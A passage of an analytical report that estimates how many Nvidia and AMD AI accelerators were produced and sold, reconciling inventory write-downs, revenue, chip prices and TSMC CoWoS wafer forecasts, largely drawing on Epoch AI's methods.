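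Dividing $390 billion by $7,000 gives 56 million accelerators, whereas Nvidia's forecast for Blackwell and early Rubin through the end of 2026 was 10 million packages. In November 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gave an even larger figure of $540 billion, which combined Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers. Commitments are useful evidence of planned growth, but a contract for memory in 2028 has not used any packaging capacity.

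### The H20 write-down

In April 2025 the US government restricted exports of the H20, and Nvidia was left with chips it had designed for China. Epoch AI divides a $1.9 billion write-down of H20 inventory by the H20's bill of materials to get 600,000 to 700,000 chips. This implies a cost of about $2,700 to $3,200 per chip.

Nvidia's total H20 charge was much larger, at $4.5 billion. It covered purchase obligations as well as excess inventory, so part of it was for supplies that had not become chips. There is also a third figure in the accounts. Nvidia's inventory provisions for all products came to $3.6 billion in the nine months to October 2025, according to Game Industry Library. At $2,900 per chip, the three amounts lead to very different counts:

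| Amount | What it covers | Chips at $2,900 each |
|---|---|---|
| $1.9 billion | H20 inventory, as Epoch AI uses it | 660,000 |
| $3.6 billion | Inventory provisions for all products over nine months | 1.24 million |
| $4.5 billion | H20 inventory and purchase obligations | 1.55 million |

Other reports also put the number of stranded H20s at 600,000 to 700,000, and Epoch AI treats the match as support for its cost estimate. The match is good evidence only if those reports didn't derive their figures from the same write-down.

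Nvidia reported inventory of $11.3 billion at the end of April 2025. Without the $1.9 billion reduction for H20 chips, it would have been about $13.2 billion. Converting the reported balance into a chip count would miss almost all the H20s, so an analyst has to add them separately.

Nvidia also produced the chips before it recorded the charge. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished 9% of them in December 2024, 69% in the first three months of 2025 and 22% in April. Because packaging starts about two months before a chip is finished, many of them used packaging capacity in late 2024.

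Few of the stranded H20 chips seem to have reached customers afterward. The US government granted licenses for some H20 sales in August 2025, and Nvidia reported about $60 million of revenue under them. At the H20's average price of roughly $12,000, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 1% of the stranded stock.

### The H200s in stock

The 700,000 H200s had not gone through a comparable write-down, so Epoch AI looks for them in finished goods. At $3,480 each, they account for about $2.4 billion, a large but possible 28% of the January balance. Above about $12,600 each, they alone would be worth more than all of Nvidia's finished goods, which is another sign that selling prices are the wrong unit value for this estimate.

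The unsold stock is surprisingly large. It exceeds the number of H200s that Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024, near the chip's peak, which Epoch AI estimates at about 680,000. The stock figure is based on one news report, and Epoch AI had to guess when Nvidia made the chips. It assigns 37% to the first half of 2025, 45% to the third quarter and 18% to the fourth, because Nvidia would be unlikely to hold finished chips for many quarters and Blackwell was taking over the production lines by the end of the year.

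A bottom-up estimate for 2025 should include nearly all of these chips, although TSMC packaged some of them in late 2024. They may take a long time to sell. A US license from February 2026 allowed only small shipments to specific Chinese customers, and Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from the license when it described it in its filings.

### AMD's MI308

AMD had the same problem with the MI308X, the accelerator it designed for China. It recorded a gross charge of $800 million in the second quarter of 2025. After the US government granted export licenses, AMD sold some of the chips and reversed $360 million of the charge in the fourth quarter. That left $440 million, or 55% of the original amount.

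At an illustrative cost of $5,000 per chip, AMD's $800 million charge covered 160,000 chips, of which it later sold 72,000 and still held 88,000. All 160,000 belong in production for late 2024 and early 2025. An analyst who adds the 72,000 sales as new output gets 232,000, which is 45% too many. Epoch AI avoids this by converting the full charge into chips and leaving the fourth-quarter MI308X sales out of its usual calculation. If the charge included any purchase commitments, as Nvidia's did, even 160,000 would be too high.

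Converting the rest of AMD's inventory is less reliable than converting Nvidia's, because accelerators are a smaller part of AMD's business, at about 21% of revenue in 2025. Epoch AI assumes they make up a higher share of inventory, 40% with a range of 15–70%, because AMD said its stock had grown mainly to support data-center products. Applied to the $2.5 billion of finished goods that AMD held in March 2026, that range gives $375 million to $1.75 billion of accelerators, nearly a fivefold difference before accounting for any error in the cost per chip.

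### The argument over Nvidia's stock in November 2025

Nvidia's inventory rose 32% in the quarter that ended in October 2025, while its supply commitments rose 63%, according to a call summary that climateerinvest (2025) reposted. Skeptical investors asked why inventory was growing when Nvidia said demand exceeded supply. To them, the increase suggested that customers were buying fewer chips than Nvidia was making.

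Nvidia explained that it was buying ahead of growth. Epoch AI quotes the company as "ordering to secure long lead-time components". In its commentary on the following quarter, Nvidia said it had secured inventory and capacity to meet demand beyond the next several quarters.

The later accounts mostly support Nvidia. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* shows that revenue grew by 22% in the disputed quarter, from $46.7 billion to $57.0 billion. Inventory therefore rose from 32% to 35% of quarterly revenue, a much smaller change than the headline suggests. A year later, inventory was 34% of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion. If the 2025 stock had been mainly unwanted chips, Nvidia would probably have had to write much of it down, and finished goods would not have shrunk by July 2026 while sales were growing.

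The skeptics had a point about China, however. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on the November call that large Chinese orders had not materialized that quarter. If Epoch AI's timing for the H200s is right, Nvidia finished about 45% of them around then, at a cost of $1.1 billion. Inventory rose by $4.8 billion in total, so unsold H200s could account for almost a quarter of the increase.

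A rise in raw materials usually means that a company expects to make more, while a rise in finished goods can mean that it is struggling to sell, so total inventory alone doesn't show which is happening. In AMD's 2025 accounts, raw materials grew from about $350 million to $909 million and finished goods doubled to $2.2 billion, but work in process rose only 11%. Epoch AI takes the rise in finished goods as a sign that some of AMD's accelerators may have been slow to sell.

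### Counting stock only once

The number of packages completed in a period depends on both sales and the change in finished stock:

packages completed = packages sold + finished stock at the end − finished stock at the start

Suppose a designer starts a quarter with 200,000 finished packages, sells 1,000,000 and ends with 350,000. It completed 1,150,000 during the quarter. In the next quarter it sells 1,200,000 and ends with 300,000, so it again completed 1,150,000, for a total of 2.3 million. An analyst who adds each quarter's closing stock to its sales without subtracting the opening stock gets 2.85 million, which is 24% too high.

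The mistake is harder to notice after a lag adjustment. In the earlier example, 900,000 accelerators were sold between April and June, and Epoch AI's method assigns the packaging of 600,000 of them to the previous quarter. At the end of March, those 600,000 were in the designer's inventory as work in process or finished goods. Adding that inventory to the estimate would count them twice.

Epoch AI uses a different source for each company to prevent this. For Nvidia, it uses the January 2026 inventory instead of the next quarter's sales. For AMD, it uses the next quarter's sales and adds only the finished accelerators AMD still held at the end of March, because they appear in neither quarter's sales.

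The January stock included about 1.5 million finished or partly packaged Blackwells, most of which Nvidia probably sold by the end of April. An analyst who extends the Nvidia estimate into 2026 and counts those sales should replace the January stock with what remained in April, to avoid counting the same chips twice. The H200s should stay in the stock figure until Nvidia sells them.

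## Checking the count against Nvidia's revenue

After corrections for lag, yield and stock, a wafer count should match the number of accelerators the designer sold. Nvidia's revenue gives a second estimate of that number. For fiscal 2027, which ends on January 31, 2027, revenue implies sales of about 6.4 million packages, while the wafer estimates imply between 8.3 million and 11.5 million. The revenue-based estimate depends on prices Nvidia doesn't publish, so the method needs testing before an analyst uses it to reject a wafer forecast.

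### From data-center revenue to chips

Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's sales has four steps:

1. Take data-center revenue and remove networking.
2. Remove software and cloud services from the computing revenue that remains.
3. Divide the rest among chip generations and models.
4. Divide each model's revenue by its average selling price.

Networking covers the switches, cables and other parts that connect the chips. Removing software and cloud services, the second step, is a much smaller adjustment. They brought in about $2 billion in 2024, when computing revenue was around $100 billion, so Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95–99% of computing revenue.

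The quarter that ended in October 2025 is a good example because Nvidia published the split between computing and networking revenue. Data-center revenue was $51.2 billion, including $8.2 billion from networking, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. That leaves $43.0 billion for computing, or $41.7 billion after a 3% allowance for software and cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that the B300 made up two thirds of Blackwell revenue in that quarter. The table uses the midpoints of its price ranges and assumes, for illustration, that Hopper chips provided 5% of hardware revenue.

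| Model | Revenue | Average price | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $26.4 billion | $43,000 | 610,000 |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $37,000 | 360,000 |
| Hopper | $2.1 billion | $26,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | $41.7 billion | | 1.05 million |

For the third step, Epoch AI groups models that Nvidia doesn't report separately, such as the H100 and H200, and treats sales of minor products such as the L40 as zero. A mistake in the split matters more when the models differ more in price. If an analyst assigns $1 billion of H20 revenue to the H100, the estimate for that revenue falls from about 82,000 chips to 35,000. Assigning $1 billion of B200 revenue to the B300 lowers the estimate by only about 4,000 chips.

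### Chip, server and rack prices

Published prices for the same chip differ partly because they cover different goods. The table converts several B200 and GB200 estimates, all from Epoch AI's collection of price evidence, into a price per package, then shows how many packages $10 billion of revenue would imply at each price.

| What the price covers | Price per package | Packages per $10 billion |
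|---|---|---|
| Production cost plus a 75–80% gross margin | $25,000–$32,000 | 313,000–400,000 |
| One B200, according to Huang | $30,000–$40,000 | 250,000–333,000 |
| Half a GB200 module, according to HSBC | $30,000–$35,000 | 286,000–333,000 |
| 1/72 of a GB200 rack, according to HSBC | $36,000 | 278,000 |
| 1/72 of a GB200 rack, according to SemiAnalysis | $44,000–$49,000 | 204,000–227,000 |

The price has to cover the same goods as the revenue. A rack includes networking equipment, and Nvidia records some of the rack's price as networking revenue. If an analyst has already removed networking from the revenue, dividing by the full rack price makes the count too low, because that price still includes networking. Some of the rack's price also goes to other companies, because server makers or cloud companies often supply the parts that aren't Nvidia's.

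The same problem affected earlier servers. In May 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight chips in an H100 server cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each, while the whole server cost around $34,000 per chip. If Nvidia sold only the eight chips, an analyst who divided its revenue by the server price per chip would undercount the chips by 29%. Nvidia did sell some complete servers, but one 2023 estimate put these at only 20% of its data-center revenue.

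Epoch AI estimates the GB200's price from rack prices, minus a share for networking, which was 18% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter it examined. Taking 18% off SemiAnalysis's estimates gives $36,000 to $40,000 per package. Epoch AI settles on $35,000 to $40,000 and widens this to $33,000 to $42,000 to allow for other uncertainty. Even across this fairly narrow range, the count varies by 27%, from 238,000 packages per $10 billion of revenue at the high price to 303,000 at the low price.

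The B300 costs more than the B200, mainly because it has about 100 gigabytes more memory. At $15 per gigabyte, that memory costs about $1,500, and with a 75% gross margin it would add $6,000 to the price. HSBC's rack estimates imply a 15% premium for the GB300 over the GB200. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each GB300 rack, or $51,000 to $55,000 per package, but Apple is a small buyer compared with the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI uses $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300. Pricing B300s as if they were B200s would make the count about 16% too high.

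### Testing the method on 7 million chips

Huang's October 2025 disclosure of 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwell packages, excluding China, offers a rare chance to test these prices. Epoch AI's model gives the following totals through that month:

| Generation | Epoch AI's model | Huang's total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
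| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | 2% too low |

The combined total looks accurate only because the errors offset each other. An analyst who needed the Blackwell count alone, for example to estimate packaging demand, would be short by 460,000 packages.

Rounding could explain the Hopper difference. If Huang rounded to the nearest million, the true number could be between 3.5 and 4.5 million. The same rounding can't fully explain the Blackwell difference, because Huang gave that total in dies and each package has two. Six million dies could mean as few as 5.5 million, or 2.75 million packages, which is still 8% more than the model's count.

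Epoch AI suggests it may have attributed too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. At the midpoints of its price ranges, its Blackwell count corresponds to about $100 billion of revenue, and the extra 300,000 Hoppers are worth about $9 billion. Moving that $9 billion to Blackwell would raise the Blackwell count to about 2.76 million, enough to match Huang's total after rounding. However, Nvidia's remarks about the two generations in 2025 were fairly specific, which makes a $9 billion mistake less likely.

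Another possible cause is that the model's prices are too high. Dividing $100 billion by 3 million packages gives an average of about $33,000, compared with $39,000 in the model. An error that large is possible, but it would put the average at the bottom of the GB200 range, even though more than a third of the packages were the more expensive B300. The product mix could explain part of the difference, because Epoch AI prices every Blackwell as part of a GB200 or GB300 system. Nvidia also sold standalone B200s and B300s, which are slightly cheaper, and some B100s, which are cheaper still.

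The B300's share could also be too high, but even if every Blackwell sold at the GB200 price, $100 billion would buy only 2.7 million. No single explanation is fully convincing, and a combination seems most likely. If $9 billion of revenue moved from Hopper to Blackwell and the average Blackwell price were 8% lower, the model would give exactly 3 million.

### Why the Hopper match is weak evidence

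The Hopper estimate is close to Huang's total partly because Epoch AI adjusted its price assumptions to keep it close. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its code had been using higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Correcting the code lowered the prices and raised the estimated number of H100s and H200s above the number Nvidia had apparently disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, and the cumulative Hopper count returned almost to its previous level.

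This was a reasonable way to improve the model, because a disclosure from Nvidia is better evidence about prices than scattered press reports. But an analyst who uses the disclosure to set the prices can't then cite the match as proof that the prices were right.

A better test of the method is to estimate the count without using the disclosure. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, excluding networking. In 2024, SemiAnalysis listed an average selling price of $24,000 for both the H100 and H200, which would imply 5.25 million chips, 31% more than Huang's total. The chip price isn't necessarily wrong, since some of the $126 billion probably came from server parts and other products, but the method would still have overestimated the count.

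Huang also said that Hopper had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Dividing Epoch AI's revenue estimate by a count of 4.2 million chips gives about $30,000 per chip. Dividing the same estimate by Huang's price would give about 5 million chips. But his price and Epoch AI's revenue may not cover the same products, so it is safer to take both figures from the same source.

The Blackwell result is a fairer test because Epoch AI left the 15% shortfall unresolved. A realistic allowance for error is therefore 15–30% for a new product whose maker has not disclosed a total, such as Rubin.

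### Hyperscale, ACIE and networking

Since May 2026, Nvidia has divided its data-center revenue by type of buyer into Hyperscale, which covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise (ACIE), which covers everyone else. Both categories therefore include revenue from accelerators and networking equipment.

In the third quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue was $60.1 billion and its ACIE revenue was $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer. An analyst who mistook Hyperscale revenue for computing revenue would underestimate the accelerator count by about 30%.

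When Nvidia introduced the new split, it still gave the old one for people who build financial models. On Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress reported $60 billion from data-center computing and $15 billion from networking. In the prepared remarks on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress gave only a growth rate for networking, 18%, which is enough to extend the series by one quarter. Data-center revenue also grew by 18%, so networking's share stayed at about 20%.

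The third-quarter headline figures don't list networking separately, so the reconciliation below again assumes it was 20% of data-center revenue. If the true share were 18% or 22%, computing revenue would change by about 2.5%. Networking was only 16% of data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and applying that share a year later would make computing revenue 5% too high.

### Fiscal 2027 revenue

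The first-quarter total in the table comes from CIO Dive, the second-quarter total from Nvidia (2026), and the third-quarter total from Nvidia's November announcement. The fourth-quarter total is a forecast.

| Quarter ended | Data-center revenue | Networking | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 26, 2026 | $75.2 billion | $15 billion | $60 billion |
| July 26, 2026 | $89.0 billion | $17.7 billion, from the growth rate | $71.3 billion |
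| October 25, 2026 | $107.6 billion | $21.5 billion, assumed | $86.1 billion |
| January 31, 2027 (forecast) | $120.8 billion | $24.2 billion, assumed | $96.6 billion |
| Year | $393 billion | $78 billion | $314 billion |

Nvidia expects total revenue of $130 billion in the fourth quarter, plus or minus 3%. The table is based on the assumption that data centers will again provide 93% of the total. Nearly a third of the year's computing revenue is therefore a forecast, and Nvidia's recent forecasts have been too low. It expected $91 billion in the second quarter and reported $96.2 billion, then expected $108 billion in the third and reported $115.8 billion. If fourth-quarter revenue is 6% above the forecast, the year's computing revenue rises by about 2%.

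The fourth quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Total revenue would grow by 12% from the third quarter, but revenue per week would grow by only 4%. An analyst who used the 12% rate to project packaging demand into 2027 would overestimate how fast Nvidia's sales were accelerating.

The $314 billion still includes some products that aren't accelerators. A 3% allowance for software and cloud services removes about $9 billion. CPUs are harder to remove because Nvidia expected nearly $20 billion of CPU revenue for the year in May 2026, but Kress did not say how much would come from CPUs sold alone and how much from those on accelerator modules. Epoch AI's prices for GB200 and GB300 systems already include the CPU on the module, so the analyst should subtract only the CPUs sold alone. Subtracting $10 billion, the middle of the possible range, leaves about $295 billion for accelerators.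 Choosing a different figure from that range can change the result by up to about 3% either way.

Two other products are too small to change the result much. Nvidia said in August that it would begin volume shipments of the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of AI processors that aren't GPUs, late in the third quarter. H200 sales to China were less than 1% of second-quarter data-center revenue, or under $0.9 billion.

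### Blackwell and Rubin prices in 2026

Epoch AI's GB300 range of $38,000 to $49,000 comes from 2025 evidence but is still reasonable for Blackwell in fiscal 2027. Nvidia raised prices in response to memory costs, but Kress said in August that the increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028. Until then, Nvidia expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall to 71–72%. Applying the old 75% margin to the new memory costs would therefore overestimate the selling price and underestimate the count.

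Rental prices aren't a substitute for the prices Nvidia charges for its chips. Nvidia said in May that the price of renting an H100 had risen 20% since the start of the year. That is evidence of strong demand for computing, but the extra money goes to the cloud company that owns the chip.

Rubin is harder to check. Shilov reported that the Vera Rubin platform brought in about $20 billion in the third quarter, but Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average system price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

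Two of Kress's statements on the August call allow a rough upper limit. Kress said that one gigawatt of data-center capacity was worth about $40 billion to Nvidia with Vera Rubin, compared with $25 billion for Blackwell. Kress also said that a planned 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million GPUs in each generation of equipment. Together, these imply:

revenue per package = $40 billion × 4.25 ÷ 1.5 million ≈ $113,000

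Removing 20% for networking leaves about $91,000. The GPUs in this calculation must be packages, because 4.25 gigawatts divided among 1.5 million GPUs is about 2.8 kilowatts each, or 204 kilowatts for a rack of 72.

The same approach works reasonably well for Blackwell. At TrendForce's estimate of 140 kilowatts per rack, one gigawatt could power about 514,000 packages if cooling and other equipment used no electricity. Dividing $25 billion by that number and subtracting the networking portion gives $39,000 per package, which is within Epoch AI's range for the GB200.

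A price of $91,000 is probably too high for Rubin, because the $40 billion includes Groq processors and other products that a buyer might not choose, and the Ohio site may use later generations of chips. But Rubin is unlikely to be cheaper than the most expensive GB300. A working range of $50,000 to $90,000, with a central value of $67,000, is wide enough to account for both points, but it is an inference, not a reported price.

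If 20% of the third-quarter Rubin revenue was networking, computing accounted for $16 billion. Suppose that doubles to $32 billion in the fourth quarter. Rubin would then bring in $48 billion for the year and Blackwell the other $247 billion:

| Generation | Revenue | Price range | Packages, central value | Packages, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $247 billion | $38,000–$49,000 | 5.7 million | 5.0–6.5 million |
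| Rubin | $48 billion | $50,000–$90,000 | 0.7 million | 0.5–1.0 million |
| Total | $295 billion | | 6.4 million | 5.6–7.5 million |

About 4.6 million of the 6.4 million packages come from the three quarters Nvidia has reported, and the other 1.8 million depend on the forecast. Pricing Rubin as a GB300 would add about 400,000 packages, or 6% of the total. The Blackwell price matters more. If Epoch AI's prices cause the same 15% shortfall as they did through October 2025, the Blackwell count should be 6.8 million, and the total would reach the top of the range.

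### The wafer count for the same year

Forecasts of Nvidia's CoWoS wafers for 2026 rose from 595,000 in July 2025, according to Morgan Stanley, to between 800,000 and 850,000 in reports from December 2025. Nvidia's share of TSMC's output was about 59% in 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures, and the same share of 1.2 million wafers in 2026 would be about 710,000.

Five corrections turn these wafer totals into packages sold.

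Annual output figures are already totals for a year, so they need no averaging. The figure of 825,000 wafers would fall to about 635,000 if the December reports had calculated it by multiplying Nvidia's year-end monthly rate by 12, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

If Nvidia sells chips eight weeks after they enter packaging, the chips it sells in fiscal 2027 entered packaging between December 1, 2025, and December 6, 2026. If Nvidia's use of wafers grew in line with TSMC's capacity, it used about 3% fewer wafers in that period than in calendar 2026. The difference would be 5% if Nvidia's fiscal year had 52 weeks instead of 53.

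**Yield.** The analyst has to convert wafers into packages before applying yield. Nvidia's October 2025 video showed 16 Blackwell packages per wafer. Nvidia hasn't given a number for Rubin, but TSMC's package sizes set a lower limit. TSMC makes packages about five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, which is 858 square millimeters. A square of five times that area is about 65 millimeters on each side, and 12 fit on a wafer. Rubin's range is therefore 12 to 16. If Rubin used 10% of the wafers in this period, the average for both generations is between 15.6 and 16, and the table below uses 15.8. A yield of 95% allows for the newer product.

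**Stock.** The lag already excludes chips still in production, so only the change in finished stock matters. If most of the 700,000 H200s remained unsold, Nvidia's finished stock of newer chips fell by roughly 100,000 between January and October 2026. Nvidia sold those chips in fiscal 2027 without using any of that year's wafers, so the analyst should add them.

**Non-GPU packaging.** Some of Nvidia's wafers may carry CPUs or network chips. Nvidia doesn't publish the split, so the table uses an assumed share of 5%. A reasonable range is 0–10%.

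| Step | Morgan Stanley, July 2025 | 2025 share of TSMC's output | Reports of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers in the year | 595,000 | 710,000 | 825,000 |
| After the lag | 577,000 | 689,000 | 800,000 |
| Packages started | 9.1 million | 10.9 million | 12.6 million |
| After yield | 8.7 million | 10.3 million | 12.0 million |
| After the change in stock | 8.8 million | 10.4 million | 12.1 million |
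| After non-GPU packaging | 8.3 million | 9.9 million | 11.5 million |
| Excess over 6.4 million sold | 1.9 million (30%) | 3.5 million (55%) | 5.1 million (80%) |
| Excess over 7.5 million sold | 0.8 million (11%) | 2.4 million (32%) | 4.0 million (53%) |

The corrections reduce each count by about 12%, mostly because of yield and non-GPU packaging. A large gap remains in all but the most favorable comparison.

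### What could close the gap

Lower prices could reconcile Nvidia's revenue with the smallest wafer forecast. Selling 8.3 million packages for $295 billion requires an average price of about $35,000. That is below the GB300 range, but close to the price that would have made Epoch AI's model match Huang's Blackwell total. The middle forecast requires an average of $30,000 and the highest requires $26,000. Those two prices are hard to believe in a year when Nvidia sold mostly GB300s and had begun selling the more expensive Rubin.

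Unfinished stock may explain more. The eight-week lag covers chips moving through production at normal speed, but Nvidia may have packaged Rubins early and held them while it prepared to ship complete racks. If work in process and raw materials were still 78% of inventory in October 2026, they had grown by about $18 billion since January. Assigning three quarters of that increase to accelerators, at $7,000 each, gives 2.0 million packages.

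This is a generous upper limit because much of the increase was memory that Nvidia had bought early, Rubin costs more to make than Blackwell, and the lag already accounts for some of the growth in unfinished chips. Even so, 2.0 million packages would close only 57% of the gap for the middle estimate and 39% for the highest.

The remaining explanation is that Nvidia used fewer wafers than the higher estimates assume. The 5.6 million to 7.5 million packages sold would require 400,000 to 535,000 wafers for calendar 2026, with a central value of about 455,000. The 825,000 wafers in the December reports would give Nvidia 69% of TSMC's output for the year, up from 59% in 2025. Those reports may have included packaging at other companies, or capacity that Nvidia reserved but did not use.

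Applying the 59% share to 2026 can also overstate Nvidia's needs. Nvidia ended 2025 with about 1.3 million finished but unsold accelerators, and the wafers for many of them count toward that 59%. Using the same share for 2026 assumes that Nvidia again made far more chips than it sold, but its stock of finished accelerators seems to have fallen.

Morgan Stanley's forecast is the closest to the revenue-based count, but not necessarily the best. The bank published it before TSMC raised its expansion plans, and the forecast is still 60,000 wafers above the top of the revenue-based range. That range is the better starting point for counting chips sold. An analyst counting chips packaged should allow for a higher number until Nvidia's January 2027 accounts show how much unfinished stock it held.

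### The SEC inquiry

The revenue-based count also assumes that Nvidia's reported revenue is correct. In *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe*, Estrada (2026) described reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating Nvidia's accounting practices. As of November 23, 2026, the precise focus was unclear, and the SEC would not confirm whether an investigation existed.

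The effect on a chip count would depend on what the SEC found. If Nvidia had overstated accelerator revenue by 5%, the estimate of 6.4 million chips would fall by about 320,000, and the gap with the wafer forecasts would widen. If it had recorded genuine sales in the wrong quarter, the annual total might hardly change.

Estrada also describes questions about Nvidia's support for loans to AI companies that buy its chips and about how Nvidia reported sales in Singapore. Loan support makes it harder to judge how much customers would buy without Nvidia's help, but the chips they receive still belong in the count. Assigning a sale to the wrong country would affect estimates for China or Singapore but not the worldwide total.

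## Checking the count against AMD's revenue

AMD sells far fewer accelerators than Nvidia, but analysts have to estimate more from its accounts. Its data-center segment combines Instinct accelerators with EPYC server CPUs, and AMD only occasionally discloses the split. An analyst has to estimate Instinct's revenue and then divide it by an estimated price, so the count includes the errors of both estimates.

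AMD (2026) reported $6.7 billion of data-center revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as a single figure. *AMD postQ* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Visible Alpha, a service that collects analysts' estimates, put accelerators at $2.8 billion and server CPUs at $3.9 billion. The average accelerator sold for $18,561 and the average CPU for $1,547. Dividing the whole $6.7 billion by the accelerator price gives 361,000 accelerators, more than twice Visible Alpha's 159,000.

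Visible Alpha's figures are also slightly inconsistent. Multiplying 159,000 units by $18,561 gives $2.95 billion, about 5% more than the stated revenue. This can happen when a service averages revenue, units and prices separately across analysts' models.

### Two anchors for 2024

AMD made two useful disclosures about 2024. Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion for the year, and chief executive Lisa Su said that revenue from the MI300 series had passed $1 billion in the second quarter. That leaves about $4 billion for the other three quarters, which Epoch AI distributes along a steady rise:

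| Quarter of 2024 | Data-center revenue | Instinct share | Instinct revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2.34 billion | 30% | $0.7 billion |
| Second | $2.83 billion | 36% | Just over $1 billion |
| Third | $3.55 billion | 42% | $1.5 billion |
| Fourth | $3.86 billion | 47% | $1.8 billion |

Instinct revenue for the four quarters adds up to $5 billion, or 40% of the segment's $12.6 billion. Epoch AI's own table puts the annual share at 44%, which would mean $5.5 billion and 10% more chips. Applying the annual average share to each quarter would make first-quarter Instinct revenue about a third too high and fourth-quarter revenue 14% too low.

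Epoch AI assumes a price of $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X, AMD's main accelerator that year. At those prices, $5 billion of revenue implies between 333,000 and 500,000 chips, or 400,000 at the midpoint price of $12,500. The low price reflects a Citi estimate that Microsoft paid about $10,000 per chip. If other large buyers got similar discounts, the count should be near the top of the range. AMD's two disclosures are also minimums, and every extra $100 million of revenue adds 8,000 chips at the midpoint price.

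### The El Capitan chips

Some of AMD's 2024 revenue came from a cheaper product, the MI300A. The US supercomputer El Capitan uses about 44,500 MI300As, and AMD delivered most of them in the second and third quarters. Epoch AI derives a price of $6,000 to $7,500 per chip by dividing the machine's cost by the number of chips.

At the middle of that range, the MI300As brought in about $300 million. The other $4.7 billion corresponds to 313,000 to 470,000 MI300Xs. Adding the 44,500 MI300As gives a total of about 360,000 to 515,000 accelerators, with a central value of 420,000. Including the MI300As lowers the average price from $12,500 to about $11,900 and raises the central count by 5%.

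The effect is larger in the quarters when AMD delivered the chips. If all the MI300As arrived in the second and third quarters, they provided 12% of those quarters' $2.5 billion of Instinct revenue. Pricing every accelerator as an MI300X would give 200,000 for the two quarters, while pricing the MI300As separately gives about 220,000. Su's $1 billion figure covers the whole MI300 series, so it has the same problem.

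### Higher revenue but similar volume in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Instinct revenue grew to about $7.2 billion in 2025. Export controls and weak demand for the MI325X, an MI300X with more memory, held sales back in the first half. The MI350 series, which includes the MI350X and MI355X, launched in June and drove a recovery.

| Quarter of 2025 | Data-center revenue | Instinct share | Instinct revenue |
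|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.67 billion | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7 billion |
| Second | $3.24 billion | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3 billion |
| Third | $4.34 billion | 40–53% | $1.7–2.4 billion |

The midpoints for the first three quarters add up to $4.6 billion, which leaves $2.6 billion for the fourth. The actual total for those three quarters could be anywhere from $3.8 billion to $5.4 billion, and any error in it shifts the fourth-quarter figure by the same amount in the opposite direction.

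Visible Alpha provides a partial check on Epoch AI's range. Its figure of $2.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026 was 209% more than a year earlier, which implies about $0.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025. That is 28% of the segment's revenue, within the range but below its midpoint.

The next step is to divide the revenue among models, because the MI350 series costs much more than its predecessors. Epoch AI puts the MI325X at 5–20% of Instinct revenue in the first quarter and 15–40% in the second, and assigns most third-quarter revenue to the MI350 series. The table below uses the midpoints of these ranges for the first half. The second-half figures are based on the assumption that the MI350 series provided 60% of Instinct revenue in the third quarter and 80% in the fourth, and the MI325X provided the rest.

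| Model | Revenue in 2025 | Price range | Packages, central value | Packages, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | $2.1 billion | $10,000–$15,000 | 170,000 | 140,000–210,000 |
| MI325X | $1.8 billion | $10,000–$20,000 | 120,000 | 90,000–180,000 |
| MI350X and MI355X | $3.3 billion | $22,000–$30,000 | 130,000 | 110,000–150,000 |
| Total | $7.2 billion | | 420,000 | 340,000–540,000 |

AMD therefore sold about as many accelerators in 2025 as in 2024, although Instinct revenue was 44% higher. The average price rose from $11,900 to about $17,100. An analyst who applied the MI300X price to all of 2025 would get 576,000 accelerators, 37% too many.

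The MI325X has the widest price range relative to its revenue. Epoch AI includes prices as low as $10,000 because large buyers may have won discounts while demand was weak. If they paid $10,000 on average, AMD sold 60,000 more MI325Xs than the central estimate.

### AMD's packaging wafers

JPMorgan estimated that AMD used 45,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and 52,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates were only 9% and 6% higher, at 49,000 and 55,000. SemiWiki's estimate that AMD had 8% of CoWoS demand in 2025 gives a similar figure, since 8% of the 645,000 wafers TSMC could have processed that year is about 52,000.

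JPMorgan's figure is the more useful test, because Epoch AI derives its own from its estimate of chip sales.

AMD's accelerators use CoWoS-S. A square interposer at the CoWoS-S size limit is about 52 millimeters on each side, and about 16 of these fit on a wafer. A cautious lower limit is 12, the number calculated earlier for TSMC's largest packages. AMD's interposers should be smaller than those, so 16 is the better-supported figure. If they are also smaller than the CoWoS-S limit, more than 16 would fit.

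The number of chips sold also needs adjusting before the comparison, because wafers measure chips packaged:

- **Lag.** The eight-week lag adds about 40,000 chips to the 2024 count. For 2025 the correction is close to zero, because AMD's AI revenue fell in the first quarter of 2026.
- **MI308X.** The chips stranded by export controls add about 75,000 to 2024. They add only about 10,000 to 2025, because AMD sold many of them that year and they are already in the sales count.
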